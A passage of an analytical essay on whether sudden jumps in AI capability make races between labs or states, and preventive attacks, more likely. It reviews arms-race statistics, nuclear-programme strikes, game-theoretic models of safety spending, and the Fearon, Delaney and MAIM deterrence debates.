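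*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which uses data on 161 countries over 75 years, is more reassuring. It found no rise in conflict in the two or three years after a country increased its military spending. A 12% increase was associated with a small fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, equal to 2% of the average risk. The lack of a short-run rise is fairly convincing because countries often spend more because they expect to fight, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is.

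But a country can raise its spending without being in an arms race, which requires a rival to do the same. Most of the conflicts in these data are also civil wars. Countries were in internal conflicts for 24% of the years in the sample and in conflicts with other states for only 3%. The average also combines opposite results for democracies, where the same 12% increase went with a 3.6% fall in long-run risk, and autocracies, where it went with a 0.84% rise. For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict. They found a reduction only when they included indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies, and that sample contained just 61 conflicts.

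The studies by Sample and by Gibler and colleagues fit the naval history better because they concern rivals arming against each other. However, none of these studies separates races that began with a technological jump from other races, so they provide evidence on whether racing makes war more likely, but not on whether jumps cause racing.

### Expected shifts in power

By one count, about 29% of 79 major interstate wars had a preemptive or preventive motive. Estimating how dangerous power shifts are also requires data on the shifts that did not lead to war and a measure of what leaders expected.

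Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) supplies such a measure. They built a statistical model that predicts each state's future power and used it to estimate the state's chance of winning a later war against another state. When that chance rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. The result supports the theory of preventive war, although leaders may not have expected what the model predicted. A state that is growing stronger may also make more demands, which would give its neighbours a different reason to start a war.

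Such a model works best for gradual change. A sudden jump is an advance that earlier data did not predict, so it would affect the forecasts only after it had happened or become visible. The study is therefore better evidence about a steadily rising power than about a breakthrough.

The largest shifts may also be missing from the record. According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a state has good reason not to start building a powerful new weapon if doing so openly would provoke an attack. If rivals can see everything, neither the shift nor the war happens, so the danger doesn't appear in the statistics. If the state can hide its work, it may be tempted to build in secret, and rivals may then attack on suspicion, even if the state is building nothing.

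### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is probably the closest recorded parallel to a rival approaching a decisive new capability. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most took place during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and the Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Peacetime attacks, such as Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, were much rarer.

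Governments considered attacks on nuclear programs more often than they made them. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called it off at the last minute. The United States considered strikes on China in the early 1960s and on North Korea in 1994. The Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, after China had the bomb, and asked for American help to attack a South African plant in the 1970s.

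Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 of states attacking nuclear facilities or seriously considering it. Past violent conflict between the two states was strongly associated with targeting, with a coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006), where zero would mean no relationship. The plausible range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is clearly positive but its strength is uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

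A power shift alone has seldom been enough to prompt an attack. The target's form of government also mattered. In Fuhrmann's survey, every state without nuclear weapons that was attacked was a non-democracy, although democracies such as Britain, France and India built the bomb too. According to an article on the political science website Good Authority, an attack typically requires a history of violent conflict.

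Fuhrmann and Kreps found little statistical sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attackers, but individual cases are less clear-cut. Fuhrmann writes that the prospect of serious military consequences was part of the reason the United States did not attack China and North Korea, and that Indian officials worried about international condemnation. The record may reflect opportunity as well as fear, because governments also choose targets they can destroy. Iraq and Syria, for example, each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked them. The record also leaves out plans that governments never made public.

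Events since 2000 fit the pattern on hostility and regime type. Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb* follows two decades of debate up to the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killed its supreme leader and struck nuclear sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations page *Conflict With Iran*. The strikes went ahead even though Iran's programme was spread over several sites, which Fuhrmann had expected to make a successful attack less likely.

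The most important difference between a nuclear programme and a sudden jump may be how much time rivals have to act. Sobek, Foster and Robison found a link between nuclear weapons programmes and the outbreak of militarized conflict. They attribute it to the slow shift in the balance of power while a state works towards a bomb, which gives its rivals both a reason to use force and the chance to do so before the work is finished. A rival that learns of a jump only after it is complete has lost that chance. It might still attack to stop the new capability from spreading or growing, but we can't infer how likely that is from the rate of attacks on slow, visible programmes.

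## Models of racing and safety spending

In real races, money, politics and secrecy change along with the technology. A formal model can narrow the gap between two competitors and hold everything else fixed, so it isolates the effect of a reset under its stated assumptions.

### Patent races

Economists began with companies competing for a patent, where only the first inventor profits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each complete a fixed number of steps. In every period, a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie.

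Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 4, a sprint costs 10, and the leader is one step from the finish.

| Follower's position | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more steps behind | Takes one step | Gives up |
| One step behind | Sprints 80% of the time | Sprints 12% of the time, otherwise gives up |
| Level | Sprints | Sprints |

With a gap of one step, both firms need to be unpredictable. If the leader always took the cheap step, the follower would sprint and force a tie, but if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would have wasted its money. The leader therefore takes the cheap step 20% of the time. That gives a sprinting follower a 20% chance of a tie worth 50, an expected gain of 10, which equals the cost of the sprint.

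When a reset closes a two-step gap, both firms race hard, whereas before only one was working, and without hurry. Models in which progress is partly luck give similar results. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both increase their efforts as the gap closes. A later laboratory test, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers's findings. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

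The chance of leapfrogging the leader keeps followers in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race in which experience builds up only with time, so a late starter might win by luck but can never become the more likely winner. If the race cannot be profitable for both firms, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit. In another version, a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final product. If the follower makes that discovery first, its chance of success jumps, and in some cases the former leader gives up at once.

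In that last version, the prospect of a jump intensifies the race, but the race can end once the jump happens, because firms quit when continuing would lose them money. A government that fears domination, however, might continue at a loss.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Patent-race models account for effort but not danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added danger, and its model became the standard one for AI racing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

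A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays only if

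s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. The chance of disaster is

1 − Δ/e

With complete enmity (e = 1), a reset that cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. A one-sided jump that widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers it from 80% to 20%. If enmity is 0.5, the same reset raises the risk from zero to 60%.

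Capability is measured in units such that, with a gap of 1, the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none. A jump that makes old advantages worthless shrinks the gap, but one that triples both teams' capability widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.6 and cuts the risk from 80% to 40%. So even a jump that leaves the ratio of two competitors' capabilities unchanged can make the race safer, if it makes capability matter more relative to haste.

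The result also requires the teams to know the gap. Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases, in which capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum μ.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is x·s·e/μ. The expected loss is x/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now has a less safe AI. The two are equal when s = μ/(e·n). If each team knows only its own capability c, the same reasoning gives s = c/(e·n − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams with complete enmity.

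| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Adding teams makes things worse in most cases. With five teams and a maximum of 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

A leader that does not know its rival has caught up has no reason to take fewer precautions. The jump from 20% to 80% therefore applies only to a reset that both sides can see. If each team sees only its own capability, a reset instead raises the risk by lowering the capability on which each team bases its precautions.

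### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so when two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this assumption. In their model, two states have scores k1 and k2, again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

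exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the older model, in which the higher score always wins.

With complete enmity, a state's expected payoff is its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. Calculus then gives its best choice as

s = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning)

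or full safety if that is more than 1. Solving this for both states at once shows what a reset does at different levels of decisiveness, when both know the gap.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score 0.2 higher wins | Disaster risk, gap of 0.8 | Disaster risk, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 69% | 25% | 48% |
| 10 | 88% | 35% | 76% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 80% |

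A reset that adds 60 percentage points of risk in a fully decisive race adds 23 when m is 4 and slightly reduces the risk when m is 2. When m is 2, the leader takes every precaution both before and after the reset, so all the danger comes from the follower. The follower takes fewer risks after the reset because it has a fair chance of winning without them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the column for a gap of 0.8, however, risk falls from 35% to 20% when the race becomes fully decisive, mainly because a reckless follower can no longer win by luck.

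They also find that revealing capabilities can lead rivals to relax if they learn they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In their main example, the two are equally risky when decisiveness is about 6. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

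Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what will work. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident and had increased spending and secrecy. The United States later tested the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The war had also spread by 1942, so greater certainty only partly explains these decisions.

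If this is right, a jump can affect risk by changing decisiveness as well as the gap between competitors. A breakthrough that shows everyone which method works leaves less to luck, which makes a level race more dangerous. One that opens an unfamiliar field may leave more to luck and make a level race less dangerous.

The loser's behaviour can also add to the danger, for example if both states run risky tests before either wins. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own safety, so it spends less on it. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is complete, and both states affect the final risk equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted.

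*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait before deploying a technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk of disaster, and the race ends with one side winning.

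If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits while it is behind, and the shared risk is lower than it would be if the follower caught up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. A jump in capability that closes the gap could therefore lead this second kind of follower to take less risk.

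Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, while one state is behind, both hold off if the most capable version carries a disaster risk above about 20% per attempt. If engineers get that risk below about 17%, both states deploy the riskiest version they can build. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk.

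### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two AI firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because the existing AI stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

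The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means keeping capability level with the safety threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the firms' behaviour falls into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible.
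- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing at all times is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that firms get when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth the danger even to two firms that trust each other. The upper limit is the profit from its own progress that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival does not. Slowing down is worthwhile above that limit even if the rival keeps racing.

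Capability never jumps in this model, but its equations show what would happen if a breakthrough suddenly lifted both firms above the threshold. They could pause until safety caught up, but meanwhile their profits would stop growing and the hazard would continue. If safety would take too long to catch up, they would keep racing forever instead.

The table uses invented values of α = 0.4, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 25% a year. The largest jump, measured in months of full-speed progress, is the furthest above the threshold that two firms with equal capabilities could be and still choose to wait. The longest delay is the longest that firms could hide their latest capabilities from each other without making pacing impossible.

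| Hazard per year | Stable behaviour | Largest jump | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing | None | None |
| 0.11 | Racing or pacing | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.15 | Racing or pacing | 8 months | 4 years |
| 0.25 | Pacing | 15 months | Any |

A jump can therefore end restraint even if it leaves the two firms exactly level. In the third row, two firms that would have paced forever from the threshold give up pacing after a shared nine-month jump.

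The last column gives the longest delay in detecting secret racing that an agreement can withstand. A firm that races secretly for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival cannot undo. With a delay of eight months and g at 0.5, the firm gains only four months of full-speed progress. If it might make a sudden jump during those months, it could gain far more, so the longest safe delay would probably be shorter than the one in the table. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay, because they would report on models before release.

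### Whether fear of disaster slows a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Let V be the value of a powerful AI, I the cost of deploying it, p the probability that it is safe, and C the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

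- for the first to deploy: pV − (1 − p)C − I
- for the other: −(1 − p)C

A catastrophe would harm both competitors equally, so it cancels out when one compares going first with going second. Going first is better if V is above I/p, but deployment is worth its full risk only if V is above (I + (1 − p)C)/p. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Competitors in that range deploy even though they expect a net loss.

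For example, let I be 10 and p be 0.5. The suicide region runs from 20 to 120 if a catastrophe costs 100, and from 20 to 1,020 if it costs 1,000. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, but the trigger for deployment stays at 20.

A competitor that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry, because it expects a catastrophe to be more likely if the rival goes first. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to hurry, and the advantage of going first disappears as the follower's share approaches half.

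The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival deploys immediately, because the second payoff is what a competitor gets in that case. If both might wait, holding back could avoid the catastrophe, so the harm from a catastrophe would affect the competitor's choice.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for that possibility by letting each of two states race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. In a simplified version of the game, the states start level, and a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If only one state races, it wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides the winner. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

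| What the states do | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |

As Tan argues, racing is better than pausing if the rival races, by 0.425 whether the loss from a catastrophe is 1 or 4. If the rival pauses, the loss from a catastrophe counts in full, and racing is better than pausing by 0.20 when that loss is 1 but worse by 0.25 when it is 4. At the higher loss, a mutual pause becomes stable, but a mutual race also remains stable, so the states need some way to trust each other.

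The full model has four possible situations, or "worlds." In Preemption, both states race, as they usually do when nearly level. In Trust, both would pause if each could rely on the other to pause too. In Safe Harmony, both pause because the danger is too great. In Subversion, a leader that is well ahead pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more likely, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

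A levelling jump can therefore move two states from Subversion, where only the follower races, to Preemption. But a jump that frightens both governments makes them see a catastrophe as worse, and may move them to Trust instead. Tan expects even a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", to change nothing, because the winner would still take everything. I think that is too pessimistic for states that have not yet committed to racing, but more plausible when each believes the other is about to deploy.

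### What racing might cost

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. An agreed limit on the share of compute each company spends on capability research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

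The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's own results are the 69 months and the 4.1%. Gan also finds that the companies race mainly because they are competing for a commercial prize. Removing that contest closes over 90% of the difference in risk, or 69% if the assumed risk of racing is 25%. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into research. Two other forces, impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds, explain less than a tenth of the pressure to race that hard, and the contest was set to supply the rest. That choice is reasonable if companies really would race that hard, which the model does not show.

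One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Safety spending alone also has limited effect. Requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety would lower the risk of racing only to 53.6%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race.

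Progress in the model speeds up but never jumps. The second half of that progress takes only about three of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. Half of the total danger comes from the time AI spends at each level of capability. The other half, which Gan calls step hazard, comes from each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger AI will behave.

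A jump would reduce the first kind of danger by shortening the time spent at intermediate levels. But it would also leave less time for safety research, and a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The step hazard from a jump would therefore be nearly three times as high if the jump came a year earlier.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that secretly restarted after two years could catch up in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts just under 19 months before the monitoring it needs costs more than the countries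 gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months.

A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A levelling jump would have a similar effect if it made the leader's extra compute less useful. A long pause can also make a later jump more likely, because a country that restarts with two years of unused chips will advance much faster than before.

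### Which conclusions depend on a jump

Few of these models contain a jump in capability, and none represents a technology that makes existing AI or weapons worthless.

| Model | How capability changes | What a jump would alter |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | In steps, or through a random discovery | Who stays in the race |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fixed from the start | The gap |
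| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Fixed from the start | The gap and perhaps decisiveness |
| Stafford and colleagues | In random steps between three levels | Whether the follower gambles |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Smoothly, up to a maximum speed | The distance above the safety threshold |
| Tan | Smoothly but unpredictably | When deployment becomes tempting |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Fixed from the start | The gap and the perceived cost of catastrophe |
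| Gan | Smoothly and ever faster | Step hazard and time for safety research |

The rise in risk from 20% to 80% comes from comparing two races with different fixed gaps. That comparison is fair if a jump arrives without warning and the competitors then have time to adjust their precautions. It leaves out what they might do if they expected the jump. A leader might stop investing in its old advantage, hurry to make the breakthrough itself, or seek an agreement while it is still ahead. Only the models by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues let competitors plan for sudden advances, and in both, the prospect of such an advance changes what a follower does.

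Tan's cancellation holds whether or not progress is smooth, because it depends only on payoffs at the moment of deployment. A jump could still change how dangerous deployment is. If deploying costs 10, an AI worth 60 is tempting to deploy as soon as the chance that it is safe exceeds one in six. On a slower path, safety research might have raised that chance to one half before the AI became worth deploying.

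The conclusions about restraint depend most on the assumption that progress is smooth. In both *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and Gan's model of a pause, an agreement can hold because a competitor that cheats gains ground gradually, which gives its rival time to respond. If a secret advance could win the contest in one step, the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating, because the response would come too late. The rival would have to detect the work before it succeeded or stop it by force, and none of these models includes the option of attacking.

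## The case that a jump could provoke a preventive attack

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer a deal to a fight. If one has an 80% chance of victory, the other could hand over roughly 80% of what is in dispute, and both would avoid the losses of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why governments sometimes fail to make such deals. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

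One answer is private information. Each government knows its own strength better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate it. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look bigger. Satellites can photograph an AI data centre but can't show what algorithms it runs.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which Delaney considers more serious. Other countries can normally punish a government that breaks a treaty by cutting trade or military cooperation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from them, so they would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. Better information does not solve this problem. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a coming shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other, a result that Patell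 and Guest treat as the standard example.

### Why the speed of a power shift matters

Suppose a declining state and a rising state are dividing benefits worth 1 in total, spread over this year and all later years. Let δ be the weight on the future, so that this year's benefits are worth 1 − δ and all later ones together are worth δ. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and the war would cost it c. Fighting now is therefore worth

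p − c

If the declining state waits a year, its chance of winning falls by Δ. The rising state will then offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is p − Δ − c. Until then, the most the rising state can offer is everything the two would have shared this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

(1 − δ) + δ(p − Δ − c)

The declining state fights if p − c is larger than this, which simplifies to

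δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

The left side is what the declining state will lose through the shift, and the right side is the most the rising state can concede this year to make up for it. The rising state can't commit to conceding more out of its later gains.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the declining state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.067 in the coming year. The table shows what happens when the chance falls by 0.2 in total, from 0.6 to 0.4.

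| How the loss arrives | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, in a year | 0.40 | 0.28 | War |
| Ten yearly steps of 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Peace is possible |
| Ten monthly steps of 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.385 | War |

In the second row, the declining state ends up just as weak as in the first, but it never loses enough in a single year to make fighting worthwhile. The third row matters for AI because progress might come in many small steps and still be very fast. Each monthly step is tiny, but a month's benefits are too small to compensate for it. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the loss is spread over about three years or more. So a quick power shift can be dangerous even if it happens in small steps.

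Patience makes war more likely in this model. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, the declining state tolerates a loss of up to 0.15 a year without attacking. With δ at 0.95, it tolerates only about 0.03, because it cares more about its future position.

The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. An attack on data centres may only delay a rival, which would make fighting less attractive than the table suggests.

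### Jumps that a rival can see coming

If a jump comes as a complete surprise, everyone assumes Δ is zero until it happens. The danger therefore comes from jumps that a rival expects or can partly see.

Suppose a government thinks its rival has a probability q of making a breakthrough within the year. The government's expected loss is then qΔ, which replaces Δ in the formula. If the breakthrough would cut the government's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2, an attack becomes worthwhile once q is above one in six. A government could therefore start a war to stop a jump that probably would not have come that year.

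According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a research summary from the American think tank RAND, uncertainty about AI could make the pressure to act especially powerful, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The formula includes only the average loss, so it leaves out the discouraging effect.

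In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considered whether China would notice in time that the United States was close to superintelligence. China has capable spies, and American AI companies are probably not secure enough to keep them out. If takeoff lasts months or years, China should have time to respond. A much faster takeoff could catch it unprepared, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Delaney thought a sudden algorithmic breakthrough was unlikely because progress had been fairly steady, but accepted that one could take China by surprise.

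How well a rival understands a jump depends on its beliefs about the technology as well as its spying. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they could have accurate reports of American progress and still fail to see what it meant.

Even a surprise breakthrough may leave some time for an attack, because new AI does not immediately become military power. Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions before it is useful. During that time, a rival that learned of the breakthrough would know its position was about to get worse. Rendall and colleagues think a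 preventive attack would be especially likely if the other side's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. Secrecy would reduce this risk while it lasted, but a leak during an intelligence explosion could create the situation they describe.

### Whether the loss would be decisive

Fearon, whose theory underlies most of these arguments, doubts that AI would create such a large shift between nuclear powers. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. To carry out such a strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the operation beforehand, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance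 of success.

The defender also has many cheap responses, such as building decoys, choosing routes at random and keeping its command systems off outside networks. If the attacker's missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia has developed the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defences.

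Fearon uses North Korea to show how little other kinds of power count against nuclear weapons. It has 7% of the United States' population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

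In the model, nuclear weapons discourage preventive war in two ways. They keep Δ small, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps its ability to resist. They also make c, the cost of war, very large. If c is greater than p, fighting is worth less than losing everything peacefully, so the declining state will not attack.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, challenges this reasoning. It argues that mutual destruction no longer deters leaders who consider the loss of their country's sovereignty worse than nuclear war. For such leaders, c is below p even in a nuclear war. But if Fearon is right, a country with a secure nuclear force would not have to choose between losing its sovereignty and nuclear war, because it could keep its sovereignty without attacking first. The Lowy argument works only where leaders believe that AI is about to take away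 their deterrent.

Leaders might wrongly believe that a jump would give a rival a decisive advantage. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than what AI can really do. Those expectations could differ widely, since even specialists disagree. Delaney estimated that a country that alone had superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

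The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. They add that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war. But they acknowledge reasons to think that leaders would hold back. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something as apparently harmless as running computers.

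Fearon expects few leaders to calmly plan a first strike. He thinks a preemptive attack in an intense crisis is more likely, and such an attack could happen after a jump that nobody had tried to prevent.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a model's training to destroying data centres. A state that expected such a response would have less reason to race ahead.

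Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a controlled one would still endanger the leader's rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to arise by default, and they think governments should make it more stable.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, each of which assumes that the previous ones are true.

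| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one person's judgments, but they show how much has to go right for MAIM to work. China would probably start with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables. If those failed, it could move on to assassinating researchers, then to missile strikes. The most extreme option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. Starting with milder measures would show how serious China was and leave time to negotiate. But China might hold back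 because it feared retaliation or expected to keep up by copying American models.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects MAIM. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He adds that whichever country reached superintelligence first could use it to block the other's attack. He fears that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and be ready to strike over ambiguous evidence.

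Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to attack first. The history of early missiles supports him, because the incentive to strike first weakened once submarines and silos protected each side's weapons. Delaney is less troubled by ambiguity. NATO has never said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

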